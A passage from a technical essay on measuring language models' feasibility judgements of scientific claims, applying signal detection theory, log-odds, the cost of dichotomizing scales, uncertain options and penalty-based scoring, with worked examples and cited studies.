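| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.64 → 0.66 | 0.39 → 0.33 | 85% → 62% | 1.7 → 0.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.65 → 0.66 | 0.36 → 0.33 | 78% → 62% | 1.1 → 0.9 |

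If the theory's assumptions hold, a moved threshold can't be the whole explanation. At a fixed d′, moving from a threshold that heavily favours one label to a neutral one raises both MCC and accuracy, so if MCC falls while accuracy rises, discrimination must have fallen too. On this reading, outcomes made all five models worse at separating feasible from infeasible claims, and three of them gained accuracy only because they stopped favouring one label so heavily. This is nearly the opposite of the paper's conclusion that outcomes tend to help.

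The reconstruction is uncertain, though. Mohammadi and colleagues took the 615 claims from a balanced benchmark but don't state how many of them are feasible. A balanced set would produce macro-F1 scores within about 0.02 of the published ones, which suggests the set is balanced but doesn't prove it. The inputs are rounded averages over five runs, and at a share of 89%, small errors in them greatly affect the result. The calculation also can't show which label was more common. The counts of true and false positives and negatives in each condition would settle the question.

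### How easily thresholds move

In other experiments, too, changing the text around a question has moved models' thresholds more than their discrimination. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) kept users' requests fixed and varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before a user's message. They wrote eight kinds of prompt, including some that favoured refusing and some that favoured answering, at three levels of detail, and gave them to 13 models. A refusal is the positive answer, so H is the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses, FA is the share of safe requests that it refuses, and a lower c means that it refuses more readily.

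The study measures each effect by partial eta squared, the share of variation that a factor explains after removing what the other factors explain. The kind of prompt had an effect of 0.286 on c and 0.080 on d′. The level of detail had an effect of 0.188 on c and a statistically non-significant 0.014 on d′. Average c fell steadily from 0.506 with vague prompts to 0.363 with the most detailed ones, while average d′ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41.

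The contrast between kinds of prompt is smaller in raw units. Average c was lowest under prompts to refuse (0.302) and highest under prompts to answer (0.553), a gap of 0.25. Average d′ was 2.46 under prompts to answer and 2.25 under prompts to rely on evidence, a gap of 0.21. Part of the difference in eta squared may come from precision, since c is half the sum of two z-values and so has half the sampling error of d′, which is their full difference. The stronger evidence is that all 13 models refused more readily under prompts to refuse than under prompts to answer, whereas the differences in d′ varied in direction from model to model.

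The evidence for frontier models is limited. Ten open-weight models each judged 850 requests, but GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each given only 28 to 30. If half of those were unsafe, a different answer on one unsafe request would change the hit rate by about seven percentage points. A language model sorted the responses into refusals and other types, and a human rater agreed with the final labels on only 72 of 105 responses from the frontier models.

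*Beyond Belief* (2026) is closer to feasibility, because its models judged how credible information was. It measures discrimination by AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one. For Llama-3.1-8B, three kinds of added message raised the criterion c by 0.28 to 0.33 and changed AUC by less than 0.005. One of the three was an unrelated message, so the model became stricter even when it was given no relevant information. The pattern has exceptions, such as Gemma-2-27B, for which a bare warning raised AUC by 0.061.

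Instructions don't reliably move the threshold. Cacioli gave small models system prompts that asked for liberal or conservative answers to factual questions. The conservative prompt shifted c by at most 0.11 and lowered discrimination by 0.11 to 0.25. An evaluator who asks a model to be stricter therefore can't assume that it will be, or that its discrimination will stay the same.

### Binary answers to graded evidence

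On an ordinary benchmark, the zero point of c is the midpoint between that benchmark's feasible and infeasible claims, so a c of +0.2 may describe quite different behaviour on two datasets. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, solved this in October by grading the evidence while keeping Yes and No as the only answers.

In their test, FLIPACT, a model reads about a physical situation and a tool, then judges whether using the tool is wise. A rule calculates how much closer the tool brings the situation to normal. For example, a very dry room is two steps below normal. A humidifier that adds two steps of moisture brings it back to normal and scores +2. An industrial dehumidifier that removes three steps leaves the room five below normal and scores −3. For every model and every question, the right answer is Yes whenever the score is above zero. Language models annotated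 the tools' properties, but the rule determines all the answers.

Dong and colleagues then fitted this curve to the answers of 44 open models:

P(Yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(s − τ)))

Here s is the evidence score. The slope a corresponds to d′, because a model that separates good actions from bad ones switches sharply from No to Yes. The crossing point τ, the score at which the fitted probability of Yes is one half, corresponds to c. A positive τ means that the model requires more evidence than the rule does.

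Of the 21 models with a well-determined τ, 18 were too reluctant to say Yes. On another benchmark, which tests whether models know when to call a software tool, Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. But Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have (c = +0.76), while Phi called it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have (c = −0.64). The accuracy figures don't show that the two models need opposite corrections.

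The graded scores also showed that models responded to the sign of the evidence and hardly at all to its size, which binary reference labels would have hidden. The median model said Yes to 13% of actions scoring −1, 40% of those scoring 0, 43% of those scoring +1 and 46% of those scoring +3. A smooth curve therefore fits the data poorly, and for nine of the 21 models the Yes rate never reached one half, which makes their τ an extrapolation. For these reasons, the team uses τ only for its sign and for ranking models. τ also closely follows c divided by d′, so it can move towards zero when discrimination improves and the threshold stays the same.

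Thresholds didn't carry over reliably from one test to another. Across 18 models, the correlation between τ on FLIPACT and c was close to zero on two of four outside benchmarks and weak on a third. On the fourth it was 0.51, but that figure depended on three models. An evaluator therefore can't measure a model's threshold once and use it to correct scores on other tests.

The strongest evidence that threshold and discrimination are separate in language models comes from an intervention. The team altered four models' internal activity in a direction that made Yes more likely, then trained an unaltered copy of each to give the altered model's answers. The copies' thresholds moved, but their discrimination showed no significant change. Their accuracy on held-out questions rose by one to five points because all four models had started out too reluctant to say Yes. Training on the correct answers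 instead improved discrimination and raised held-out accuracy by 17 to 24 points.

An evaluator of scientific claims could use the same design by inventing outcomes. For the germanium claim, these might range from a fall of half a kelvin to a rise of one kelvin, all with the same measurement error. A model that uses the evidence should switch to "feasible" near the claimed rise. However, every FLIPACT question was built around a single quantity that a rule can vary, and few scientific claims have one.

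### A preference for the word "no"

A threshold estimated from yes-or-no answers also reflects any bias towards one of the two words. To separate this bias from the threshold, Dong and colleagues reversed the question for 16 models, asking, for instance, whether using the tool was a mistake, so that No favoured acting. A model with a high threshold for acting should then often answer Yes, while a model biased towards the word "No" will keep answering No.

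Four of the 16 models, three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B, tended to answer "No" whichever way the question was worded. They said "Yes" to only 15% to 20% of the original questions and, with one exception, to 9% to 26% of the reversed ones. Once the team removed this preference for "No", the four models' thresholds were within one unit of zero. The other 12 models were still reluctant to act, so their thresholds were not just a preference for "No".

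A simpler calculation works with ordinary binary labels. Suppose a model answers Yes to 40% of claims when asked "Is this feasible?" and No to 60% of the same claims when asked "Is this infeasible?". It has judged 40% of the claims feasible under one wording and 60% under the other. The average, 50%, is the better estimate of how readily it accepts claims, and half the difference, 10 points, is its preference for "no". *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) uses this half-difference in several languages and finds an average preference for "no" of 11 points under plain questions, though the size depended heavily on the combination of model and language.

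*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar tendency. The models leaned towards "no" whether it meant agreement or disagreement, whereas people who answer surveys tend to agree with whatever the question proposes. In English, replacing a neutral choice between A and B with a yes-or-no question increased the answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. However, *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) finds a strong bias towards "yes" in some models and towards "no" in others.

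A constant preference for one word cancels out when the evaluator compares c between evidence conditions, unless the evidence changes that preference, for example because a long list of failed experiments is full of negative words. The reversed question therefore belongs in every evidence condition, not only in the claim-alone run. However, reversed wordings gave noisier answers in FLIPACT, and a model that misreads the negation will appear to have changed its judgement.

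### What to report

The most useful thing an evaluator can publish is also the cheapest: the hit rate and false-alarm rate in every condition, with the number of claims behind each. Readers can then work out accuracy, MCC, d′ and c for themselves. When a rate is exactly 0 or 1, z is infinite, so Gupta and Tanwisuth add half an answer to the count and one to the total:

H = (hits + 0.5) / (feasible claims + 1)

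The same correction applies to the false-alarm rate. The d′ and c values should come with intervals, again from resampling whole papers. In a balanced test of 615 claims, with one run per condition and the pairing ignored, the standard error of a difference between two conditions is roughly 0.15 for d′ and 0.08 for c. A test of that size can detect a moderate change in threshold but only large changes in discrimination.

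The temperature setting should stay the same throughout. Cacioli expected it to move only the threshold, but raising it from 0.1 to 2.0 also increased the measured discrimination, while one Llama model's share of correct answers fell from 59% to 34%. The study measured discrimination from the probabilities models gave to their own answers, and a higher temperature spread those probabilities out without adding knowledge.

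The formulas for d′ and c also assume that support varies as much among feasible claims as among infeasible ones. An evaluator can test this by plotting z(H) against z(FA) at several thresholds, since equal spreads give a straight line with a slope of 1. In Cacioli's study the slope was below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, temperature and question set, ranging from about 0.52 to 0.84, which means that support varied more among correct answers than among incorrect ones. The three models were small, and the study compared correct with incorrect answers instead of feasible with infeasible claims. The slope for feasibility could therefore be different, but there is no good reason to assume it is 1.

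If the slope is below 1, d′ is too high for strict models and too low for lenient ones. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* describes an observer who has some ability to detect a signal but whose estimated d′ drops to zero when the threshold is lenient enough. A moved threshold can then look like a change in discrimination, even though d′ is supposed to keep the two separate.

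An adjusted measure, d_a, takes the slope k into account and equals d′ when k is 1:

d_a = √[2 / (1 + k²)] × [z(H) − k × z(FA)]

For Claude Sonnet 3.7 on Matter-of-Fact, a slope of 0.6 would mean that retrieved papers cut discrimination from 1.48 to 0.97, a much larger loss than under the equal-variance assumption. With a slope of 1.3, discrimination would be 1.14 with or without the papers. One set of binary answers gives only one point on the line, which isn't enough to estimate the slope, but a rating scale can give several points, one for each threshold. The shift towards "infeasible" doesn't depend on the slope, because Claude accepted fewer claims of both kinds once it had the papers.

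## What an unchanged label can hide

Evidence can also change a model's estimate a lot without changing its label. Suppose a model gives the germanium claim a 95% chance of being feasible, then 60% after reading some of the experiments. It answers "feasible" both times. If its estimate for another claim falls from 52% to 48%, that label does change, so a count of label changes includes only the smaller change in estimate.

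Log-odds put the two shifts on a common scale:

log-odds = ln[p / (1 − p)]

Log-odds are 0 at even odds, positive above that and negative below. They are useful for measuring the effect of evidence because, under Bayes' rule, a given piece of evidence adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever their starting value.

| Probability before and after | Log-odds before and after | Size of shift | Label |
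|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 → 0.60 | 2.94 → 0.41 | 2.54 | unchanged |
| 0.52 → 0.48 | 0.08 → −0.08 | 0.16 | changed |

To justify the first shift, the evidence must be about 13 times as likely if the claim is infeasible as if it is feasible. The second shift requires a ratio of only 1.2. Moving the threshold away from even odds would change which shifts leave the label unchanged, but there would always be some. d′ and c cannot reveal these shifts because both are calculated from the labels.

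### How many claims are within reach

The number of label changes therefore depends on how many claims start near the threshold, as well as on how far the evidence moves them. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, gives an approximation, developed for models that have been shrunk to save memory. Applied to feasibility labels, it is:

share of labels that change ≈ ½ × density of claims at the threshold × average size of shift

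The density is the share of claims per unit of distance from the threshold, measured in log-odds. The formula includes a factor of one half because only a shift towards the threshold can change a label. It assumes that shifts are small, go either way equally often and don't depend on how close a claim already is. For compressed models, its typical predictions were within about 10% of the observed rate on every set of texts. Shifts caused by scientific evidence are less balanced, because a run of negative results moves most claims in the same direction.

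In a hypothetical example, evidence lowers model X's log-odds by 0.5 on every claim and model Y's by 1.0. Each model's starting log-odds follow a normal distribution centred on the threshold, with the standard deviations shown.

| Model | Shift | Spread on dataset A | Labels changed on A | Spread on dataset B | Labels changed on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 | 1 | 19% | 2 | 10% |
| Y | 1.0 | 4 | 10% | 2 | 19% |

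Model Y responds to evidence twice as strongly as model X on both datasets. But on dataset A, where most of Y's initial judgements are confident, Y changes about half as many labels as X. An evaluator who used only dataset A would wrongly conclude that X is more sensitive to evidence.

Real models show parts of this pattern. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), Yu, Xie and colleagues added typing errors to French test questions and removed accents and apostrophes. In all six models, correct answers turned wrong most often in the quarter of questions where the top two answers had been closest in probability. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) reported a similar link in compressed models.

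In the French study, labels and probabilities also rank models differently by how much the edits hurt them. The heavier edits lowered accuracy by 0.7 points for Qwen3-32B and 1.3 for Qwen3-14B. But log loss, which penalizes giving the right answer a low probability, rose more for Qwen3-32B (0.023) than for Qwen3-14B (0.018). The difference is small, though the two larger Gemma models show the same reversal.

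### The cost of cutting a scale in two

Statisticians have long known what it costs to replace a measurement with "high" or "low". Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, considered two quantities with a joint normal distribution, which here could be the strength of the evidence and the model's judgement. Cutting one of them in two multiplies their correlation by:

h / √[p(1 − p)]

Here p is the share of cases on one side of the cut and h is the height of the standard normal curve at that point. For a cut at the mean, the factor is 0.399 / 0.5, or about 0.80, so the correlation shrinks by a fifth and the share of variance that one quantity explains in the other falls by 36%.

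Splitting graded scores into two categories makes real effects harder to detect. In Cohen's example, a study of 80 cases has a 78% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30. Splitting the scores lowers that chance to 57%, the same as using only 50 cases with unsplit scores, so it is equivalent to discarding 38% of the data. *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables* (MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues, 2002) reports an equivalent loss of 36% for a correlation of 0.40 and 50 cases. At that rate, 615 binary judgements give the same statistical power as about 390 graded ones.

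The loss is larger when the cut is more uneven. It is about 55% for a cut one standard deviation from the mean. GPT-4o chose one label an estimated 89% of the time when it was given only the claim, and a cut that uneven would lose roughly 64%.

If the reference label is also a graded quantity cut in two, the correlation falls further. Cohen applied the 0.80 twice and put the loss at 60% of cases, but MacCallum and colleagues point out that this is a mistake. For two cuts at the mean, the correct result is:

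correlation after both cuts = 2 arcsin(r) / π

The mistake hardly matters for weak correlations, but it matters more for strong ones. When r is 0.40, the correct figure is 0.26 and Cohen's method gives 0.25. When r is 0.90, the correct figure is 0.71 and Cohen's method gives 0.57.

All of this assumes normal distributions, which models' judgements may not follow. Cohen thought the multipliers might be 1% to 15% higher in real data, and accepted that a cut can raise a correlation when the relationship is close to a step. A cut can also raise a correlation by chance. In simulations by MacCallum and colleagues with 50 cases and a true correlation of 0.10, the correlation after the cut was at least as high as the one before it in 41% of samples. A stronger result with binary labels is therefore not evidence that they are the better measure.

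Under the standard theory of measurement error, reducing a model's noisy probability to a binary label makes it less reliable, so noise does not justify the cut. MacCallum and colleagues simulated a measure with a reliability of 0.80, meaning that 80% of its variance was real. Cutting it at the median reduced reliability to between 0.50 and 0.60, depending on how they defined the true score.

Evaluators sometimes use binary labels even when experts have supplied a finer scale. *SMART* (2026), which tests a system for verifying claims, converts the five-level SFBench ratings into "supported" for positive scores and "refuted" for negative ones. It drops the claims that the experts found most evenly balanced, leaving 183 of 197. An expert's "moderate doubts" (+1) and "95% confident" (+2) both become "supported".

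### When little is lost

The best defence of binary labels is that they may lose little information. If a model gives nearly every claim a probability of 0.02 or 0.98, the labels preserve almost all the information in those probabilities. MacCallum and colleagues accept this kind of exception when an analysis shows two distinct groups with a clear boundary, but they insist that researchers test for the groups instead of assuming them.

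For language models, the evidence is mixed. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested 30 open models in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) and found that those trained to follow instructions often gave their chosen answers probabilities near 1. But when *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested various models on yes-or-no questions about the ordinary meaning of words, several instruction-trained models gave probabilities across the whole range from 0 to 1. A wide range doesn't show how many answers fall in the middle, so an evaluator has to check the distribution for the specific model and claims.

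When a provider reveals the probabilities of possible answers, *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) offers a simple way to calculate the probability a model gives to a claim being true. The model must answer A or B, and the evaluator divides the probability of the letter that means "true" by the total for both letters. The study randomises which letter means "true", because swapping them had a large effect. A histogram then shows how many claims lie between, say, 0.1 and 0.9. Each evidence condition needs its own histogram, because a claim that is outside this range when shown alone can move into it when evidence is added.

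Repeated runs are an alternative at a temperature of 1, but not at the 0.1 that Mohammadi and colleagues used. For a model that answers immediately in a single word, a temperature of 0.1 multiplies the log-odds between the two answers by ten. A model with a probability of 0.60 for "feasible" would then give that answer 98% of the time, and the evaluator would mistake an effect of the setting for near-certainty.

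Binary labels can hide important changes even when a histogram shows every probability near 0 or 1. A fall from 0.999 to 0.95 leaves the label unchanged but is a shift of about 4 in log-odds, larger than the hidden shift in the germanium example. This shift matters when measuring a model's sensitivity to evidence, though not when deciding only whether a claim is more likely than not.

### Do models overcommit on partial evidence?

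Mohammadi and colleagues nevertheless draw a conclusion about confidence from binary labels. They write that models given partial evidence appear to "overcommit, rather than reverting to uncertainty", and that this explains why such evidence can do more harm than none.

Their prompt makes this hard to establish, because it tells an unsure model to pick a label anyway and put its doubts in an explanation of one to three sentences. A model that follows this instruction will produce the same labels as one that has no doubts.

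The scores do support part of the conclusion. With half the experiments and no outcomes, four of the five models were 8 to 19 points less accurate than with the claim alone. Their accuracy wouldn't have fallen if they had ignored the uninformative text and kept their original answers, so the text changed some of their labels.

The harm came from describing experiments without their results. It is less clear that it came from the evidence being partial, because the same four models also did worse when given all the experiments without results. When given half the outcomes, their accuracy was one to three points higher than with the claim alone, although MCC didn't improve. If models generally anchored on whatever partial evidence they had, half the outcomes should have lowered accuracy too.

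The claim about overcommitment has no direct support. A model that returned to uncertainty would have to guess, and its accuracy on a balanced set would fall towards 50%. GPT-4o scored 52% with half the experiments and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 48%. GPT-4o wasn't guessing at random, because its macro-F1 of 0.44 implies that it gave roughly nine claims in ten the same label. That label was probably "feasible", which it also gave to 99% of the REASONS statements in this condition. But a model that gives every claim a 0.55 probability of being feasible produces the same labels as one that gives every claim 0.95, and only the second is overcommitted.

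Feasibility, as the team defines it, depends partly on whether experiments could test the claim, and a list of experiments suggests that they could. A model might also answer "feasible" for that reason, without having a view about the result.

Other research makes overconfidence plausible. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that instruction-trained models were significantly worse calibrated than their base models when asked for their confidence. But this is a general tendency, and it doesn't show that partial evidence makes overconfidence worse.

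The explanations could help, but Mohammadi and colleagues scored them only with ROUGE, which measures how many words a text shares with a reference text and, as they acknowledge, doesn't assess the reasoning. For every model, ROUGE was lowest when the model was given experiments without outcomes (0.17 to 0.20, against 0.21 or 0.22 for the claim alone). Honest hedging could produce this drop. For example, a model might label the germanium claim feasible and explain that the samples were measured but no transition temperatures are given. A reference explanation based on the paper would include the finding that the temperature didn't rise. The cautious explanation would share few words with it and score low, as would a confident explanation that was wrong.

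### Coding the explanations for doubt

If the team kept the models' outputs, people could check the explanations for stated uncertainty without running the models again. They could use the definitions that Costello and colleagues wrote for their expert ratings as a scale. Without the direction of the judgement, those definitions reduce to three levels: minor or no doubts, moderate doubts, and no strong argument either way. A separate code could record the reason for doubt, such as a missing result, conflicting results or an experiment that doesn't match the claim.

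Coding a sample of the explanations would be enough. With 100 claims, five models and three conditions (half the experiments, half the outcomes, and all of both), there are 1,500 short explanations, which one person could code in a little over eight hours at 20 seconds each. Two people should independently code at least a few hundred, without seeing the model's label or the reference label, so that the evaluator can measure their agreement with kappa. They can't be completely blind to the condition, because the explanations cite the evidence. A language model could then code the rest if it agreed well enough with the people.

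Every condition uses the same claims, so McNemar's test applies again, this time to the codes "doubt stated" and "no doubt stated". If 30% of claims changed code between two conditions, 100 claims would be enough to reliably detect a difference of about 15 points for each model. The comparison should be between partial and full evidence, because the published prompt is the one for full evidence and the claim-alone prompt may not have asked for uncertainty in the same way.

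The most useful figure would be the share of wrong labels that came with a stated doubt. If models given half the experiments usually warned that the other results were missing, there would be little basis for calling them overcommitted, even with accuracy near 50%. The case for overcommitment would be much stronger if they gave wrong labels without any warning and stated doubt no more often than they did with full evidence. Coders should count only doubts about the claim itself, since a model may add "further research is needed" to every answer.

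This coding is much easier than judging whether an explanation is scientifically sound. Costello and colleagues gave that task to specialists because automatic scoring remains an open problem. But the coding measures what a model reports, which may differ from the probability behind its answer. When Zhang, Zhang and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10, the ratings had an average correlation of 0.135 with the models' answer probabilities. Coding could therefore show whether models warn readers when evidence is missing, but not how much their underlying judgements changed.

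## Adding an uncertain option or a graded scale

Coding a model's explanations finds doubt only after the model has chosen a label. An evaluator could instead let the model express doubt in its answer, by adding an "uncertain" option or by replacing the two labels with a scale from "clearly infeasible" to "clearly feasible". Mohammadi and colleagues decided against this because extra categories would add variation. Experiments show that they do, but how hard this variation is to separate from the effect of the evidence depends mostly on how the test is designed and scored.

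### More labels need more thresholds

A model needs one threshold to choose between two labels, two if there is an "uncertain" option in the middle, and four for a five-level scale. Each threshold may differ between models, prompts or evidence conditions, and the thresholds need not shift together.

Thresholds can differ a lot even between releases of the same model. Dong and colleagues found thresholds of +2.18 and −1.10 for two releases of Mistral-Small-24B on the FLIPACT evidence scale, which runs from −3 to +3.

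The table shows an invented example in which a model judges a balanced set of claims with a d′ of 1, close to most of the values for Matter-of-Fact. The model's estimates are the same in every row, and only its use of the middle category changes.

| Answers allowed | Right | "Uncertain" | Wrong | Accuracy if "uncertain" counts as wrong | Accuracy without the "uncertain" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
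| Two labels | 69% | – | 31% | 69% | 69% |
| Three labels, narrow middle | 60% | 17% | 23% | 60% | 73% |
| Three labels, wide middle | 40% | 49% | 11% | 40% | 79% |

The model with the wide middle category looks either much worse or much better than before, depending on how the evaluator treats "uncertain". If new evidence widened the middle category from the narrow range to the wide one, 32% of the labels would change. An evaluator counting label changes would interpret this as sensitivity to evidence, although no estimate had moved towards either answer.

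The objection to extra categories is valid, but they enlarge a problem that binary labels already have. A moved threshold changes binary labels too, as it did for Claude Sonnet 3.7 on Matter-of-Fact.

### How models use an uncertain option

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, tested how adding an "Unknown" option changes models' answers. In the current version, GPT-5.4-nano, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each judged whether 1,000 conclusions were true or false, given a set of premises. The premises always determined the answer, so "Unknown" was never correct. Adding it as a third option lowered average accuracy by 19.8 points, and the models chose it 34.5% of the time. On exam questions with four options, adding it lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points. A feasibility label is more like the true-or-false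 questions, where the effect was large.

The team also reworded the option as "Indeterminate" and "I don't know", which made no significant difference. Even the random words "Triangular" and "Cerulean" changed how often models took the extra option by at most 6.2 points. Ling and colleagues conclude that the presence of an extra option matters, regardless of its meaning. But one response described "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty", which suggests that models work out what a third option next to "true" and "false" must mean. Either way, an evaluator can't expect to remove the effect by renaming the option.

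When the team removed the "Unknown" option and repeated the questions that had drawn it, the models got about 66% right. If they guessed at even odds whenever they didn't have the answer, they could have answered about 32% of these questions without guessing, so that share of the hedging was unjustified.

But the questions on which the models chose "Unknown" were harder than average, because the models had scored 79% on the full set before the option existed and scored about 91% on the questions they still answered afterwards. As in the invented example, they gave fewer right answers overall, but a larger share of the answers they gave were right.

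The models also chose "Unknown" for 85.1% of a separate group of questions that the premises left open. Treating 85.1% as a hit rate and 34.5% as a false-alarm rate gives a d′ of about 1.4. By that calculation, the models separated open questions from settled ones fairly well but answered "Unknown" too often.

The effect may not be the same size in the strongest current models, because all three main models are small, inexpensive versions. In Google's Gemma family, instruction-tuned models chose "Unknown" far more often than their base models at the two smallest sizes, but the difference nearly disappeared at 26 and 31 billion parameters.

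Fu, Kang and Zhao (2026), in *CalBrief*, found similar hedging in a task closer to feasibility. Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini Flash rated how well small collections of papers supported 96 conclusions. Adding "uncertain" and "insufficient evidence" to the two labels "moderate" and "weak" lowered the average macro-F1 from 0.530 to 0.223. The fall was statistically significant for every model and both versions of the prompt.

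Much of that drop comes from the scoring. The reference label was always "moderate" or "weak", so a model that chose "uncertain" was always marked wrong. Fu and colleagues point out that a model that chooses "uncertain" when a case gives little information therefore gets the same score as one that chooses it arbitrarily.

They therefore merged the two new labels into "weak" after collecting the answers, which recovered most of the loss for all three models. Claude's macro-F1 was then higher than with two labels in every condition, reaching 0.647 in the best one, against 0.555. The best merged scores for the other two models were slightly below their two-label scores, at 0.608 against 0.622 for GPT-4o and 0.513 against 0.550 for Gemini.

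Even Claude's gain of 0.09 is uncertain. With 96 conclusions, it could be partly chance. The best condition also gave Claude notes on gaps and scope in the evidence, and the two-label prompt didn't include these notes.

Fu and colleagues kept the reference labels binary partly because two annotators had agreed poorly on a finer classification of the types of mismatch between a benchmark and a claimed ability. Their kappa was 0.20, based on four items. The annotators agreed on all 12 conclusions that both had labelled as "moderate" or "weak". Neither result shows whether people could apply four levels of strength reliably.

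### When an extra label has no clear meaning

Models may also use an extra label to mean the same thing as an existing one. In *Beyond Keywords*, Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2025) asked four small models whether sentences were ableist towards autistic people. In the first round the models could answer 1 (ableist), 0 (not ableist) or −1 (unrelated, or in need of more context). In the second round they saw the same sentences in a different order and could answer only 1 or 0.

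The models often used 0 and −1 interchangeably. DeepSeek gave one sentence a −1, explaining that it was not ableist, and later gave it a 0 for the same reason. It also gave scores outside the three-label scheme, including 0.5 for "undecided" and 8 for "incorrect". DeepSeek and Gemma-2 became noticeably more consistent with two labels, while Llama-3 and Mistral were almost perfectly consistent with either two or three.

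Rizvi and colleagues conclude that two labels capture enough nuance for the task. Their results support a narrower conclusion, because their −1 label covered both sentences unrelated to autism and sentences that needed more context. A sentence unrelated to autism is also not ableist, so both 0 and −1 describe it correctly. A label that meant only "needs more context" might have worked better. Greater consistency also doesn't imply greater accuracy, since a model that answered 0 to every sentence would be perfectly consistent.

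### Changing the numbers on a scale

Scores on a graded scale can also depend on the scale's range. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models score 150 items from six benchmarks, once on each of three scales (0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100). They compared the average human score with the average model score using an intraclass correlation (ICC), which is 1 when the two sets of scores are identical. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls if one group consistently scores higher than the other.

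| Range | Human-model ICC |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 |

All raters could use fractions, so a rater scoring out of 5 could give 3.7, which is equivalent to 74 out of 100. The differences therefore come from the range of numbers, and the study doesn't test how many categories a scale should have. The best range was 0–100 for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing and 0–10 for judging chatbot answers, though each task had only 25 items.

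Some models scored the same items inconsistently across scales. After the team converted all scores to a common range, the average ICC between one model's scores on the three scales was 0.95 for toxicity ratings but 0.74 for chatbot answers. For Mistral-7B, the smallest model, the ICC for chatbot answers was 0.48. An evaluator who used 0–5 in one evidence condition and 0–100 in another could easily mistake an effect of the scale for an effect of the evidence. Using the same scale in every condition avoids this.

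### Scoring decides whether "uncertain" is worth choosing

The studies of "Unknown" and "uncertain" did not penalize wrong answers more than hedges. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that if a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, abstaining is never the best choice, because any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks reviewed in the paper gave no credit for "I don't know".

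They propose that each question should state a confidence target t and a matching penalty:

penalty for a wrong answer = t / (1 − t)

A right answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. A model with a probability p of being right can then expect this score from answering:

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

The expression is positive only when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 for a target of 0.5, 3 for a target of 0.75 and 9 for a target of 0.9. (The paper gives 2 for a target of 0.75, but a penalty of 2 corresponds to a target of two thirds.)

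For feasibility labels, a penalty of 1 for a wrong label is too small to make "uncertain" a better choice than guessing. The more likely of two labels always has a probability of at least 0.5, so choosing it never has a negative expected score. With a penalty of 3, "uncertain" is the best choice whenever the model gives the claim between a 25% and a 75% chance of being feasible. Stating the penalty therefore defines both edges of the middle category, while offering "uncertain" without one leaves the edges up to each model.

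The penalty also determines which way of answering looks best. These are the average scores per claim for the model in the invented example:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Two labels | Narrow middle | Wide middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| 3 | −0.23 | −0.08 | 0.08 |

The model has the same information in all nine cases, but a penalty of 3 reverses the order. The drops in accuracy that Ling and colleagues reported and the drop in macro-F1 in CalBrief both belong to the top row, where hedging can only lose points. These results show that models hedge when it doesn't help their score, but not that hedging would harm a user for whom a wrong answer is worse than no answer.

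Kalai and colleagues leave open whether models can follow a stated target. An evaluator can test this by giving a model the same claims with several targets. As the target rises, the model should choose "uncertain" more often, and its accuracy on the remaining claims should stay above the target.

The scheme also treats "uncertain" only as a refusal to answer. If experts chose "uncertain" as the reference label because the evidence was evenly balanced, a model that answers "uncertain" is right and should earn the full point. Kalai and colleagues accept that right, wrong and "I don't know" are still too few categories, and call them a "false trichotomy".

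### What a fixed scale can reveal

A graded scale can register changes that two labels miss, and it keeps the task just as fixed if the scale is the same in every evidence condition. In the germanium example, the fall from 95% to 60% left the binary label unchanged, but it would probably lower a rating on a five-level scale by one level.

The extra thresholds also let the evaluator plot a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. As Cacioli explains, each level of a rating scale acts as a "virtual criterion". The evaluator can count only the highest rating as "feasible", then the top two, and so on, and calculate a hit rate and a false-alarm rate each time. The curve plots the hit rates against the false-alarm rates.

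Suppose a model rates 300 feasible and 300 infeasible claims from 1 to 5:

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible claims | 22 | 42 | 48 | 66 | 122 |
| Infeasible claims | 82 | 92 | 62 | 44 | 20 |

The four possible cuts give these results:

| Ratings counted as "feasible" | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | d_a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 only | 0.41 | 0.07 | 1.26 | 1.07 |
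| 4 and 5 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 1.12 | 1.06 |
| 3 to 5 | 0.79 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| 2 to 5 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 1.07 |

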